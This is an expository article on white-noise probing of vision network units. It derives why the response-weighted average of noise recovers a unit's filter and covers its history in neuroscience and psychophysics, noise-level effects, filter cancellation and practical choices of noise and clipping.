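# Probing vision networks with Gaussian white noise

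## What white-noise probing is and where it comes from

White-noise probing is a method for finding which patterns in an image drive the response of one part of a trained vision network. An experimenter feeds the network many random images, records how the chosen part responds to each, and analyses the images and responses together. The method comes from neuroscience and from psychophysics, the study of perception through people's responses to controlled stimuli. Researchers in both fields could control what went into a brain and measure what came out, but could observe little of what happened in between. The method therefore requires only that a system give some response to each input.

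*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) gives a small example of the whole procedure. It uses a convolutional network trained to sort grey 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The network's first layer holds a set of convolutional filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the 25 pixels under the filter by the corresponding weights, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. One filter at one position therefore produces a single number for each image. A *unit* is any such scalar output inside a network, and the sum is the unit's *pre-activation*. The network then applies a nonlinearity to the sum, commonly a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result is the unit's *activation*.

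To probe this unit, the experimenter draws each of the 784 pixel values independently from one normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Images made in this way are *Gaussian white noise*. "White" means equal power on average at all spatial frequencies, which follows from the independence of the pixels. Zero stands for the average grey, so negative pixels are darker than average and positive ones brighter. The network processes the image x, the experimenter notes the response r, and the cycle repeats, a million times in Borji and Lin's case. The last step is a weighted mean over all N images:

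a = (1/N) · (r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + r_N x_N)

This is the *response-weighted average*. Suppose the filter has a large positive weight on its central pixel. Noise images in which that pixel is bright tend to produce high pre-activations, so they count heavily in the sum. Images in which it is dark tend to produce negative pre-activations, and a dark pixel times a negative response also contributes positively. If r is the activation after a ReLU, many of the dark-centred images get a weight of zero instead. The average is bright at the centre in both cases. Pixels outside the 5 by 5 patch don't affect the response, so their contributions cancel more closely as N grows. The result is a map the size of the image, nearly flat except for one patch, which shows the filter up to a scale factor.

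The patch is the unit's *receptive field*, the part of the image that can affect it. The term also covers the pattern of weights inside that part. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note that some people use it more loosely for the stimulus that excites a neuron most, so readers have to check which sense an author intends. Receptive fields grow with depth. Borji and Lin also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They show four layers, whose receptive fields measure 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 14 by 14 pixels in the first three and cover the whole image in the fourth.

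A *linear-nonlinear unit* applies one linear filter w to the image and then one scalar nonlinearity f, so its response is f(w·x). The first-layer unit above is one, with its bias absorbed into f. Chichilnisky (2001) proves in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* that the noise average is proportional to w for a model neuron of this form. A unit deeper in the network combines the outputs of many such units and is generally not linear-nonlinear itself. Its noise average is still easy to compute but is no longer a copy of any filter in the network, which causes most of the difficulty in using the method.

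### History

The idea of learning about an unknown system from its response to noise comes from the mathematics of electrical circuits. It goes back to Norbert Wiener's *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory*, lectures that an MIT progress report began to print in April 1958. In the preface to the book version, as quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks, Wiener describes the shot effect, a random fluctuation in electric current, as "a suitable input for testing nonlinear circuits". He writes a system's output as a sum of terms of rising order: a constant, a weighted sum of the inputs, a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and so on. The weights at each order form a kernel. When the input is white noise, the terms are uncorrelated, so an experimenter can measure each kernel separately. In *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, Lee and Schetzen (1965) gave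 a simpler way to measure the kernels. They correlated the output with the input, which avoids the orthogonal expansions of the original procedure.

The response-weighted average is the first-order term of this series. Estimating terms of much higher order is rarely practical, because an image of 784 pixels already has 307,720 distinct second-order weights and about 81 million third-order ones. Chichilnisky writes that the full analysis has had limited use on neurons because of the size of the data sets and because high-order kernels are hard to interpret. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, add that the nonlinearities of sensory neurons cut off at zero or saturate, so they tend to need polynomials with many terms. A ReLU also cuts off sharply at zero, so the same problem applies to networks. Most later work instead assumed that the neuron's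 response depends on only one or a few linear filters of the stimulus, and put almost no restriction on the shape of the nonlinearity.

Physiologists adopted the method through research on hearing. De Boer and Kuyper (1968) wrote *Triggered Correlation* in the laboratory of an ear, nose and throat clinic in Amsterdam. They wanted to compute cross-correlations with an average-response computer, which needed a synchronisation pulse for each stretch of signal it averaged. They generated a pulse each time one of the signals crossed a threshold in either direction, and showed that for Gaussian signals the machine's output is then proportional to the true correlation. A nerve cell's spikes can serve as the pulses, so neuroscientists call the result a spike-triggered average.

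They also call the method "reverse correlation". Ringach and Shapley (2004) explain in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* that the name describes the order of calculation, which starts from each spike, looks back a fixed time to the stimulus that preceded it, and adds that stimulus to a running sum. Starting from the stimulus and looking forward gives the same result. Working backward is quicker because a neuron is silent in most time bins, and silent bins add nothing to the sum. A network that processes one still image at a time has no delay to account for, and "reverse correlation", "spike-triggered averaging" and "white-noise analysis" all reduce to the formula above.

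Ringach and Shapley credit Erich Sutter with what was, to their knowledge, the first such map of a cell in the visual cortex, in 1975. Sutter recorded the position of a moving dot on one analogue tape and the spikes of a cat neuron on another. He then played the two back with a small offset and let each spike trigger a camera, so that the averaging happened on the photographic film. Jones and Palmer (1987) mapped cells in the same area by flashing small bars at random places in the receptive field and correlating spikes with the bar positions 50 milliseconds earlier. Their stimulus was "sparse" noise, which is blank at any one place most of the time, whereas Gaussian white noise is "dense", with every pixel varying all the time. Ringach and Shapley point out that a linear system gives the same map with both kinds of noise, but a nonlinear one may not.

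Psychophysics developed a closely related method, which Borji and Lin trace to Ahumada (1996), who added noise to a test of vernier acuity, the ability to see whether two lines are aligned. In the standard design, an observer sees one of two signals in noise and says which it was. The experimenter sorts the noise images by the answer and subtracts the mean of one group from the mean of the other. The difference is a *classification image*, which estimates the template the observer uses to tell the signals apart. The response is a label rather than a neuron's spike count, but the logic is the same: noise that happens to resemble a signal makes the observer more likely to report that signal.

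By 2001, according to Chichilnisky, neuroscientists often used noise to study a cell's selectivity without an explicit model of the response, or else assumed that the response was linear. Chichilnisky's paper presented a guide to the procedure based on the linear-nonlinear model and tested it on the macaque retina. The stimulus was a flickering coloured checkerboard with squares 60 micrometres wide. For one cell, the average showed a bright centre with a weak, darker ring around it, and it faded to nothing for frames more than about 200 milliseconds before a spike. Once the filter w is known, one can estimate the nonlinearity by computing w·x for every stimulus, grouping stimuli with similar values, and plotting the mean spike count in each group. Schwartz and colleagues later wrote a practical guide to the second-order extension, spike-triggered covariance, which can find several filters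 where the average finds at most one.

Borji and Lin applied spike-triggered averaging and classification images to deep networks, and left the covariance method to later work. They probed single units in convolutional networks, and also averaged the noise samples that a classifier gave the same label, for convolutional and recurrent networks, multi-layer perceptrons and logistic regression. They chose these methods because they work on any black box and make few assumptions. The result is reasonably described in their paper as only a first-order approximation of what a network does.

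### What changes when the neuron is a unit in a network

A network with frozen weights gives the same response to the same image every time, up to rounding, as long as the experimenter switches off any randomness used in training, such as dropout (the random silencing of units). The only sampling error then comes from the finite number of noise images. Chichilnisky's model of a neuron, by contrast, ends in a random spike generator, so the same stimulus can give two spikes on one trial and none on the next, and the experimenter has to average away this randomness as well as that of the images. Barrett and colleagues also describe neural recordings as sparse, noisy, limited and non-stationary (the neuron's behaviour can drift during the recording). With networks, the experimenter can also test two of them, or one before and after a change, on identical noise, and much of the sampling error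 can then cancel in the difference between their maps.

Each trial takes little time. One of Chichilnisky's examples uses a display that refreshes 75 times a second, which would show a million frames in about three hours and forty minutes. Borji and Lin ran a million images through standard ImageNet classifiers on a single graphics processor in 13 seconds to 2 minutes 15 seconds, depending on the network. To reach those speeds, they had to shrink the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The classifiers had learned from images of 224 by 224, which have 49 times as many pixels, so a faithful probe of a large network takes much longer than these times, though still not long by the standards of physiology.

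A feed-forward network also has no memory, which makes the analysis simpler. For a neuron, the stimulus is everything on the screen over about the past fifth of a second. In Chichilnisky's example, a display with just 256 pixels gives 11,520 numbers per stimulus, because each pixel has three colour values at each of 15 time steps. Successive stimuli overlap in time, so they are not independent. For a network, the same display gives 768 numbers, and each image is drawn independently. The assumption that a response depends on the present stimulus and not on earlier responses holds exactly for a feed-forward network, but only approximately for real neurons, which cannot fire again immediately after a spike.

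In a network, we can also record the same unit before or after its nonlinearity. Recording before it gives the pre-activation in its own units, and the nonlinearity itself is specified in the code. For a neuron, spike counts measure only the output, so the quantity that corresponds to the pre-activation, which Chichilnisky calls the generator signal, has to be inferred. Its scale stays unknown because doubling the filter and halving the sensitivity of the nonlinearity predicts the same spikes.

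The formula therefore needs one small change, which is to divide the weighted sum by the number of images. Neuroscientists divide it by the total number of spikes, and Borji and Lin write their definition that way. This works for spike counts because they are never negative. But pre-activations can be positive or negative, so their total can be close to zero, which makes the map's values very large, or below zero, which swaps bright and dark in the map.

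Noise probing is most useful for units beyond the first layer. A first-layer unit's weights can be viewed directly as an image, so a noise map is useful mainly as a check that the probing code works. Deeper units apply their weights to the activations of the layer before, so those weights do not form an image, but a noise map is in pixels at any depth. The other common method, activation maximisation, starts from an image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the unit's response. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, call such a search closed-loop, because each new image depends on earlier responses, and class spike-triggered averaging as open-loop. Their own search uses no gradients and allows 100 evaluations per input dimension, which for a 32 by 32 colour image would be 307,200 evaluations for one run on one unit. They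 run it more than once because a run may not end at the highest peak. A search with gradients needs far fewer steps, but it must also be repeated for every unit, while one batch of noise can be used for all the units in a network at the same time. Optimisation returns an image near a peak of the response, possibly a very unusual one, whereas the noise average summarises how the response varies across many featureless images. A unit that responds only to something as specific as a wheel may hardly respond to any of them.

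## Why the response-weighted average of noise recovers a unit's filter

A response-weighted average from N noise images contains sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The average approaches E[r x], where x is a noise image, r is the unit's response to it, and E[·] is the mean over all possible noise images. For a linear-nonlinear unit, this limit is the unit's filter times a single number. For a unit deeper in the network, it is σ² times the *average gradient*, which is the derivative of the response with respect to the image, averaged over noise images.

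### Before the nonlinearity

A first-layer unit has weights w and a bias b, so its pre-activation is z = w·x + b. At pixel i, the average approaches

E[z xᵢ] = w₁E[x₁xᵢ] + w₂E[x₂xᵢ] + … + bE[xᵢ]

Different pixels are independent and have mean zero, so E[xⱼxᵢ] is zero unless j and i are the same pixel. The bias term is zero too, because E[xᵢ] is zero. One term remains, wᵢE[xᵢ²], and E[xᵢ²] is the variance σ². The same holds at every pixel, which gives

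E[z x] = σ²w

Dividing the map by σ² therefore gives the weights themselves, with the right sign and scale. For example, a unit that applies the weights (3, −4) to a two-pixel image gives the map (3, −4) when σ = 1, whatever its bias. The derivation assumes that the pixels are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance. Whether they are normally distributed matters only when there is a nonlinearity.

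### After the nonlinearity

The activation is f(z), where f is the nonlinearity. The sum above no longer splits into one term per pixel, because f acts on the whole weighted sum. Chichilnisky avoids this problem with a symmetry argument. Each noise image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and w as an arrow from the origin. Every image has a partner on the opposite side of the arrow, at the same distance from both the arrow and the origin.

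With w = (3, −4), the image (1, 0) has the partner (−0.28, −0.96). Both have length 1, and w·x is 3 for both. Gaussian white noise makes images of equal length equally likely, and these two produce the same response whatever f is, so they enter the average with equal weight. Their sum is (0.72, −0.96), which is 0.24 times (3, −4), because the parts perpendicular to w cancel. All noise images pair off in this way, so the average lies along w.

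Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues illustrate the same result with a cloud of points in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* (2004). The noise images form a round cloud centred on the origin, and the average measures how far the images that caused a response are shifted, as a group, from that centre. A ReLU unit with zero bias responds to the half of the cloud on the side w points towards, and the centre of mass of that half lies in the direction of w. Weighting by response strength moves the average further in the same direction.

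Symmetry gives the direction of the map but not its length. To find the length, let t be the component of a noise image along w, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The density p of that distribution has a convenient property: its slope at t is −t/σ² times its height, so t p(t) = −σ²p′(t). For a function g that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts then moves the derivative from p to g:

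E[t g(t)] = σ²E[g′(t)]

Statisticians call this Stein's lemma, after Charles Stein. The activation is a function of t alone, g(t) = f(‖w‖t + b), where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The slope of g is ‖w‖f′(z). Multiplying by the direction w/‖w‖ gives

E[f(z) x] = σ²E[f′(z)]w

The only difference from the pre-activation result is the factor E[f′(z)], the average slope of the nonlinearity over the noise. This factor is the same for every pixel, so the nonlinearity rescales the map without changing the relative sizes of its pixels.

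Engineers know this result as Bussgang's theorem, which Julian Bussgang published in 1952. When a Gaussian signal passes through a device that distorts its amplitude, the correlation between input and output equals the input's correlation with itself times a constant that is the same at every delay. For a vision unit, pixels take the place of moments in time, so each pixel's correlation with the activation equals its correlation with the pre-activation times a constant that is the same for every pixel.

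### The factor for a ReLU

A ReLU has a slope of 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. Its average slope is therefore the share of noise images that switch the unit on. Since z follows a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ‖w‖, that share is Φ(b/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below u. The result is

E[ReLU(z) x] = σ²Φ(b/(σ‖w‖))w

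For w = (3, −4), the length ‖w‖ is 5. With σ = 1 and b = −5, the factor is Φ(−1) = 0.159, and the map is (0.476, −0.635). With b = 0 the factor is 0.5 and the map is (1.5, −2). The pre-activation gives (3, −4) in both cases. The ratio between the two pixels is always −3 to 4, and the bias and the noise level affect only the size of the map. For this filter, the factor takes the following values:

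| σ | b = −5 | b = 0 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.579 |

Stronger noise pulls every factor towards one half, because the bias becomes small relative to the random part of z. At b = 0, the factor is one half. A ReLU's output equals ½z + ½|z|, and the ½z term contributes ½σ²w to the average. The ½|z| term has the same value for an image x and its negative −x, so the contributions of the two images cancel. This cancellation explains Chichilnisky's observation that two-valued noise, with every pixel either black or white, also recovers the filter of a half-wave rectified cell.

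An experimenter who can record only activations can still recover the weights, including their scale. The share of noise images with a nonzero activation is an estimate of the factor Φ(b/(σ‖w‖)), so dividing the map by σ² and by that share gives w. The bias is then the value of b for which the factor equals the observed share. In the example, a share of 0.159 and a map of (0.476, −0.635) give w = (3, −4) and b = −5.

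The factor for a ReLU is never exactly zero, but it can be too small to be useful. If the bias lies three standard deviations of w·x below zero, about 1,350 images in a million switch the unit on. At five standard deviations, the expected number is 0.3 in a million, and the map will most likely be blank. This may be why Borji and Lin found "some dead filters" when they probed their CIFAR-10 network with ReLUs, although they do not give a cause. They replaced the ReLUs in the convolutional layers with tanh, an S-shaped function whose slope is positive everywhere, so its factor cannot be zero. But this changes the network under study. Measuring a first-layer unit's pre-activation instead gives a map at full strength, even if the ReLU after it never switches on.

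The result also holds for nonlinearities with a jump. For a unit that outputs 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, the average slope becomes the density of z at the threshold. With w = (3, −4), b = 0 and σ = 1, that density is 0.080, and the map is (0.239, −0.319), again a multiple of w.

Many recent networks use the GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies z by Φ(z). Its slope is negative where z is below about −0.75, so its average slope can be negative. For a unit with b = −2, the average slope is −0.08 when σ‖w‖ is 0.5, and the map is a faint negative of the filter, with bright and dark exchanged. When σ‖w‖ is 5, the average slope is 0.34 and the map has the right sign. Someone who probes such a unit after its nonlinearity with weak noise could therefore conclude that it prefers the opposite pattern. This would be correct for small changes around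 a grey image, but wrong for the images that excite the unit most.

### The parallel result in regression

The response-weighted average is also a form of linear regression. Suppose an analyst fits the response with a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, minimising the mean squared error. With white noise, the best weights approach E[r x]/σ², the noise map divided by the variance. Borji and Lin give the corresponding formula for correlated pixels.

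The statistician David Brillinger published the parallel result for regression in the early 1980s. In his model, the outcome is an unknown nonlinear function of one weighted sum of normally distributed predictors, plus random error. Ordinary least-squares regression ignores the nonlinearity but still estimates the weights correctly up to a common factor. By Stein's lemma, that factor is again the average slope of the function.

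A linear fit can therefore describe the response badly and still point in the right direction. For a ReLU unit with zero bias, the best linear fit accounts for 73 per cent of the variance of the activation over noise images. For the unit with w = (3, −4), b = −5 and σ = 1, it accounts for 37 per cent, because a linear fit cannot reproduce an activation that is zero for most images. In both cases the fitted weights are an exact multiple of w. If the unit applies a single filter, a low score for the linear fit is not by itself evidence that the map is wrong.

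### Units at any depth

Stein's lemma also applies to deeper units, which are generally not linear-nonlinear. Hold all the pixels but one fixed, apply the lemma to the remaining pixel, and then average over the others. The result for pixel i is E[r xᵢ] = σ²E[∂r/∂xᵢ], where ∂r/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the response changes with that pixel. For all pixels together,

E[r(x) x] = σ²E[∇r(x)]

The gradient ∇r(x) lists the rates at which the unit's response r changes with each pixel of the image x. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, state the more general identity for Gaussian noise whose pixels may be correlated. The response-weighted average equals the noise's covariance matrix times the average gradient, so correlations blur the map, and multiplying by the inverse of the matrix removes the blur. For white noise, the matrix is σ² on the diagonal and zero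 elsewhere.

The identity requires a response that has no jumps and doesn't grow too fast, but it makes no assumption about filters. Networks of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling layers meet both conditions. Their responses have kinks where a ReLU switches on, but a noise image falls on a kink with probability zero. For a linear-nonlinear unit, the gradient is f′(z)w at every image, so the earlier formula follows.

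Adding the same faint pattern m to every noise image changes the unit's mean response by approximately m·E[∇r(x)]. A bright pixel in the map therefore means that brightening that pixel raises the response on average across the noise images, though in some of them it may lower the response or have no effect. A linear-nonlinear ReLU unit has only two possible gradients, w and zero, so their average has the same direction as w. A deeper unit's gradients can point in many directions, and their average may not resemble any of them.

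The identity gives a second way to compute the map. Software for training networks already calculates gradients by backpropagation, so an experimenter with access to the weights can average the unit's gradients over noise images. Both averages approach the same limit, but their sampling errors differ.

### What a second-layer map contains

For the second layer, the average gradient has an exact formula. Suppose that the first layer has filters w₁, w₂, … with biases b₁, b₂, …, each followed by a ReLU, and that a second-layer unit adds up their activations with outgoing weights v₁, v₂, …, plus a bias. Its pre-activation changes with the image only through the first-layer units that are on. Its gradient at any image is therefore the sum of vₖwₖ over those units. Averaging over noise images gives

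E[z₂ x] = σ²(v₁p₁w₁ + v₂p₂w₂ + …), with pₖ = Φ(bₖ/(σ‖wₖ‖))

Here z₂ is the second-layer pre-activation and pₖ is the share of noise images that turn on the ReLU of first-layer unit k. The map is a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by its unit's outgoing weight and by pₖ. The formula holds even if the first-layer units are strongly correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

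In a convolutional network, a second-layer unit receives input from the same first-layer filter at several positions, so the sum includes several shifted copies of each filter. For a unit with a 3 by 3 kernel over 32 first-layer channels, the sum has 288 terms. The nine copies of each filter share the same p, except where the filter extends past the edge of the image. If there is a max-pooling layer between the two convolutions, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, pₖ becomes the probability that unit k is on and has the largest activation in its group.

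Borji and Lin compared the filters they derived from noise with the network's trained kernel weights, and report that the two are "exactly the same". This formula predicts a match for the first layer, up to scale and sampling error, but the two cannot match in general for later layers. A second-layer kernel has a separate grid of weights for each first-layer channel, while the noise map of a second-layer unit in their digit network is a single 14 by 14 pixel patch that mixes all those channels.

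Neuroscience has a well-studied case in which an average mixes several filters. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall simulated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model that accumulates input current, loses charge at a steady rate, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold and then resets to zero. The model's exact filter is known to be an exponential that gives less weight to older input. The reset removes the effect of input from before the last spike, so the interval between spikes determines where the exponential is cut off. The spike-triggered average combines all these shortened filters, weighted by how often each interval occurs, and includes some further effects of earlier spikes. The resulting average was not exponential and decayed at the wrong rate. A feed-forward network has no reset, but its ReLUs also select different filters for different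 inputs, and you can't tell from looking at the average that it combines several filters.

### Why the map depends on the noise level

For a linear-nonlinear unit, a change in σ rescales the map. For a second-layer unit it can change the pattern as well, because the shares pₖ respond differently to σ. Consider two first-layer filters, w₁ = (3, −4) with bias −5 and w₂ = (4, 3) with bias 5, and a second-layer unit that adds their activations with weights of 1. After division by σ², the map of its pre-activation is p₁w₁ + p₂w₂:

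| σ | p₁ | p₂ | Map divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.977 | (3.98, 2.84) |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | (3.84, 1.89) |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.579 | (3.58, 0.05) |
| 10 | 0.460 | 0.540 | (3.54, −0.22) |

Weak noise rarely overcomes the negative bias of the first filter, so the map shows almost only the second. Strong noise activates each filter about half the time. As the noise gets stronger, the map's lower weight goes from clearly positive to slightly negative. Each map is the correct average gradient for its noise strength, so a statement such as "this unit prefers a bright second pixel" is incomplete without the value of σ.

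As σ approaches zero, units with a positive bias are always on and units with a negative bias are always off, so the map approaches the gradient at a uniform grey image. As σ grows very large, every pₖ approaches one half, and the map of a second-layer pre-activation approaches half the sum of all the terms vₖwₖ. This is half the map the network would have without any ReLUs. Both limits reflect little of what the network has learned about when to switch its units on. At intermediate σ, the map also depends on the sizes of the biases.

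Physiologists see a similar dependence in neurons. Rajan, Marre and Tkačik (2012), in *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*, list it among the failures of linear-nonlinear models. A model fitted with white noise of one variance can predict responses poorly when the variance is higher or lower. Their example is contrast adaptation, in which a neuron adjusts its sensitivity to the range of the input. A frozen feed-forward network does not adapt over time, but its maps can change with σ because a different mixture of units is on. A change in the maps is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an adaptation mechanism.

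### Before and after the nonlinearity in deeper layers

In the first layer, the maps before and after the nonlinearity have the same direction, but this is no longer true in the second layer. If a second-layer unit has its own ReLU, the gradient of its activation is zero whenever that ReLU is off. The weight of each first-layer filter k is then the share of images that switch on both the filter and the second-layer unit, rather than the share that switch on the filter.

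For example, let w₁ = (3, −4) and w₂ = (4, 3), both with zero bias, and let the second-layer pre-activation be ReLU(w₁·x) − ReLU(w₂·x). The first filter excites the unit and the second inhibits it. Each ReLU is active for half the noise images, so with σ = 1 the pre-activation map is ½w₁ − ½w₂ = (−0.5, −3.5).

The second-layer ReLU passes a positive value only when the first filter is on and its output exceeds that of the second. Both filters have length 5 and are at right angles, so their outputs are independent and have the same distribution. In a quarter of the images, the first filter is on and the second is off. In another quarter both are on, and the first has the larger output in half of those. The weight of the first filter is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The second filter is on and has the smaller output in only 1/8 of the images, so the activation map is (3/8)w₁ − (1/8)w₂ = (0.625,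 −1.875).

The first pixel is dark in the pre-activation map and bright in the activation map, and the angle between the two maps is 27 degrees. The ReLU discards the images in which inhibition was stronger, which removes most of the inhibitory filter's contribution. Both maps are correct averages, but the activation map covers only what changes the unit's output, while the pre-activation map includes everything that raises or lowers the unit's pre-activation.

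The same reasoning extends to any number of layers. A unit's map is a sum over all the paths from the image through successive ReLUs to that unit. Each path contributes its first-layer filter, multiplied by the later weights along the path and by the probability that every ReLU on the path is on at the same time. From the third layer onwards, these probabilities have no simple formula in terms of Φ, because the pre-activations of later layers aren't normally distributed. An experimenter has to estimate them from the noise, and estimating the map itself is easier.

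### When opposite filters cancel

The sum of filters in a second-layer map can come to nothing. Take a unit that computes

ReLU(w·x) + ReLU(−w·x)

Each first-layer filter is on for half the noise images, so the map is σ²(½w − ½w), which is zero at every pixel. The unit still responds strongly, because its value is |w·x|, the strength of the pattern w, whether bright on dark or dark on bright. For w = (3, −4) and σ = 1, the mean response is 4.0 and its standard deviation is 3.0. The map is blank because an image and its negative produce the same response, so their contributions to the average cancel. Any unit with this symmetry has a blank map, however complicated its computation.

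Whether this happens depends on the outgoing weights. If the unit subtracts the second activation instead of adding it, it computes ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x), which equals w·x for every image. The unit is then exactly linear, and its map is σ²w. Chichilnisky suggests that something similar may explain why certain cells in the visual cortex fit the linear-nonlinear model surprisingly well, since nonlinear inputs that cover different ranges of contrast may combine into a roughly linear response. A unit's depth is therefore a poor predictor of whether its average will be informative.

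The two filters cancel exactly only if they are on equally often, which will rarely happen in a trained network. Partial cancellation can mislead more than a blank map. Suppose the filter w has a bias of −5 and the filter −w has a bias of zero, with the same w and σ as before and outgoing weights of 1. The map is (0.159 − 0.5)w, or (−1.02, 1.37). It looks like the receptive field of a unit that prefers −w, and it does not show that the unit also responds to w.

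The standard example from neuroscience is the complex cell of the primary visual cortex, which responds to an edge or bar at a certain orientation, regardless of its exact position or whether it is light or dark. Simoncelli and colleagues describe the usual model of such a cell, which squares the outputs of two filters with the same orientation, one symmetric and one antisymmetric, and adds them. The response-weighted average of the noise is zero, even though the firing rate depends on both filters. Trained networks may well contain similar units, since recognising an object often requires tolerance of small shifts and changes of contrast.

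### The conditions for the result

The main conditions of Chichilnisky's proof are that the unit is linear-nonlinear and that the noise is radially symmetric, meaning that all images of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise is the only radially symmetric noise with independent pixels. Other radially symmetric noise would also give the right direction for a linear-nonlinear unit, but the exact factor E[f′(z)] and the average-gradient identity rely on Stein's lemma, which requires a normal distribution.

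Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, studied how quickly the average approaches its limit for linear-nonlinear neurons and when that limit recovers the filter. The same symmetry condition appears there. Recovery also requires a nonzero constant between the average and w, but Chichilnisky does not discuss the possibility that it is zero. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues make this requirement explicit. The nonlinearity can be arbitrarily complicated, and even discontinuous, but it must shift the mean of the images that cause a response away from the mean of all the images. In the notation used here, E[f′(z)] must not be zero. It is never zero for a ReLU, but it is always zero for |z| or z² with zero bias.

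In the conference version of this work, *Convergence Properties of some Spike-Triggered Analysis Techniques*, Paninski calls such conditions "extraneous". Someone probing a network can make the noise symmetric but can't control the unit's nonlinearity or the number of filters behind it. A blank map is therefore ambiguous. If the unit's response hardly varies over the noise images, the noise probably fails to drive it. If the response varies a lot and the map is still blank after many images, the likely cause is cancellation, and the experimenter needs the response-weighted covariance to find the filters.

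## Choosing the noise, the recording point, the estimator and the number of images

Real experiments only approximately meet the conditions for recovering a filter. The network's preprocessing can shift and rescale the noise, the valid pixel range can cut off its tails, and computing time limits the number of images. Some of these deviations are harmless or easy to correct, but others distort the map in ways that using more images does not fix.

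### The noise

Most vision networks expect normalised images. The usual preprocessing for ImageNet classifiers takes pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), subtracts 0.485 from the red values, 0.456 from the green and 0.406 from the blue, then divides by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 respectively. Each channel then has a mean near zero and a standard deviation near 1 over the training images. The simplest option is to skip this step and feed the noise directly into the first layer. Zero then represents the average colour of the training images, and noise with σ = 1 has about the same pixel contrast as those images.

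An easy mistake is to draw zero-mean noise on the 0-to-1 scale and then preprocess it. The red values then reach the network with a mean of −2.1, the value for black, so the experiment probes the network around a black image. The shift adds the same amount to a first-layer unit's pre-activation for every image, as a change in its bias would, so the unit may be on for a very different share of the images.

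Noise with a nonzero mean also adds a term to the map, equal to the mean response times the mean pixel value. *V1T* (Li, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2023) probed networks that predict neural responses in mouse visual cortex, and subtracted from each finished map its mean. This removes the constant offset, but also any overall preference of the unit for bright or dark images. Subtracting the noise's mean pixel value from the images before averaging removes only the offset.

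The right σ depends on the question, since the map of a deeper unit can change with σ. A reasonable start is σ = 1 in normalised units, with repeats at half and double that value. Even at the same σ, the response of a unit that sums over a broad, smooth region varies less with noise than with photographs, because photographs have most of their contrast in coarse structure, while white noise spreads it evenly over all spatial frequencies.

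### Clipping and other non-Gaussian noise

A normal distribution has no limits, so some noise values fall outside the range from black to white. A monitor cannot show these values and an image file cannot store them. A network accepts any number, so clipping is necessary only when the images pass through a file or an interface that enforces the range. In that case, a small σ keeps the effect of clipping small. Chichilnisky used a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.16 for each colour of the display, which puts black and white about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. The table compares this choice with stronger noise around the same mean.

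| σ before clipping | Values clipped | Variance left | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2% | 99.7% | −0.06 |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 92% | −0.55 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 52% | −1.39 |

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is zero for a normal distribution, −1.2 for uniform noise and −2 for noise with only two equally likely values. The variance lost to clipping affects even the map of a linear pre-activation. At σ = 0.25, dividing by the nominal σ² would shrink the map by 8 per cent, and dividing by the measured variance corrects this. If the mean is not midway between black and white, clipping also shifts the mean and skews the noise, so the experimenter should measure the mean of the clipped images and subtract it.

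After a nonlinearity, the change in the distribution's shape matters too. Take a ReLU unit with w = (2, 1) and b = −2, and noise in which each pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are four possible images:

| Image | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −5 | 0 |

Only the first image contributes, so the map is (0.25, 0.25). Its direction is (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), an error of 18 degrees. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 gives (0.37, 0.19), which has the correct direction, and uniform noise of the same variance gives (0.30, 0.21), which is 8 degrees off. With b = 0, two-valued noise also gives the correct direction, (1, 0.5). A test with zero bias can therefore miss errors in the filter that appear when the unit has a threshold.

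Samengo and Gollisch (2012) point out in *Spike-triggered covariance* that this bias does not depend on the amount of data, so using more images does not reduce it. Paninski proves more generally that for any noise without radial symmetry, there is some nonlinearity for which the average stays wrong even with infinite data.

For most filters in a vision network, the bias is much smaller than in the two-pixel example. The map's value at a pixel depends on how the response changes with that pixel while the rest of the weighted sum varies. In the example, the rest of the sum is a single pixel with two possible values, so whether the unit crosses its threshold depends heavily on which pixel changes. When a filter covers many pixels, the rest of the sum has many independent terms and is close to normally distributed, by the central limit theorem. Any one pixel changes the sum only a little. The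 average slope of the nonlinearity is then nearly the same for every pixel, and a factor shared by all pixels does not change the map's direction.

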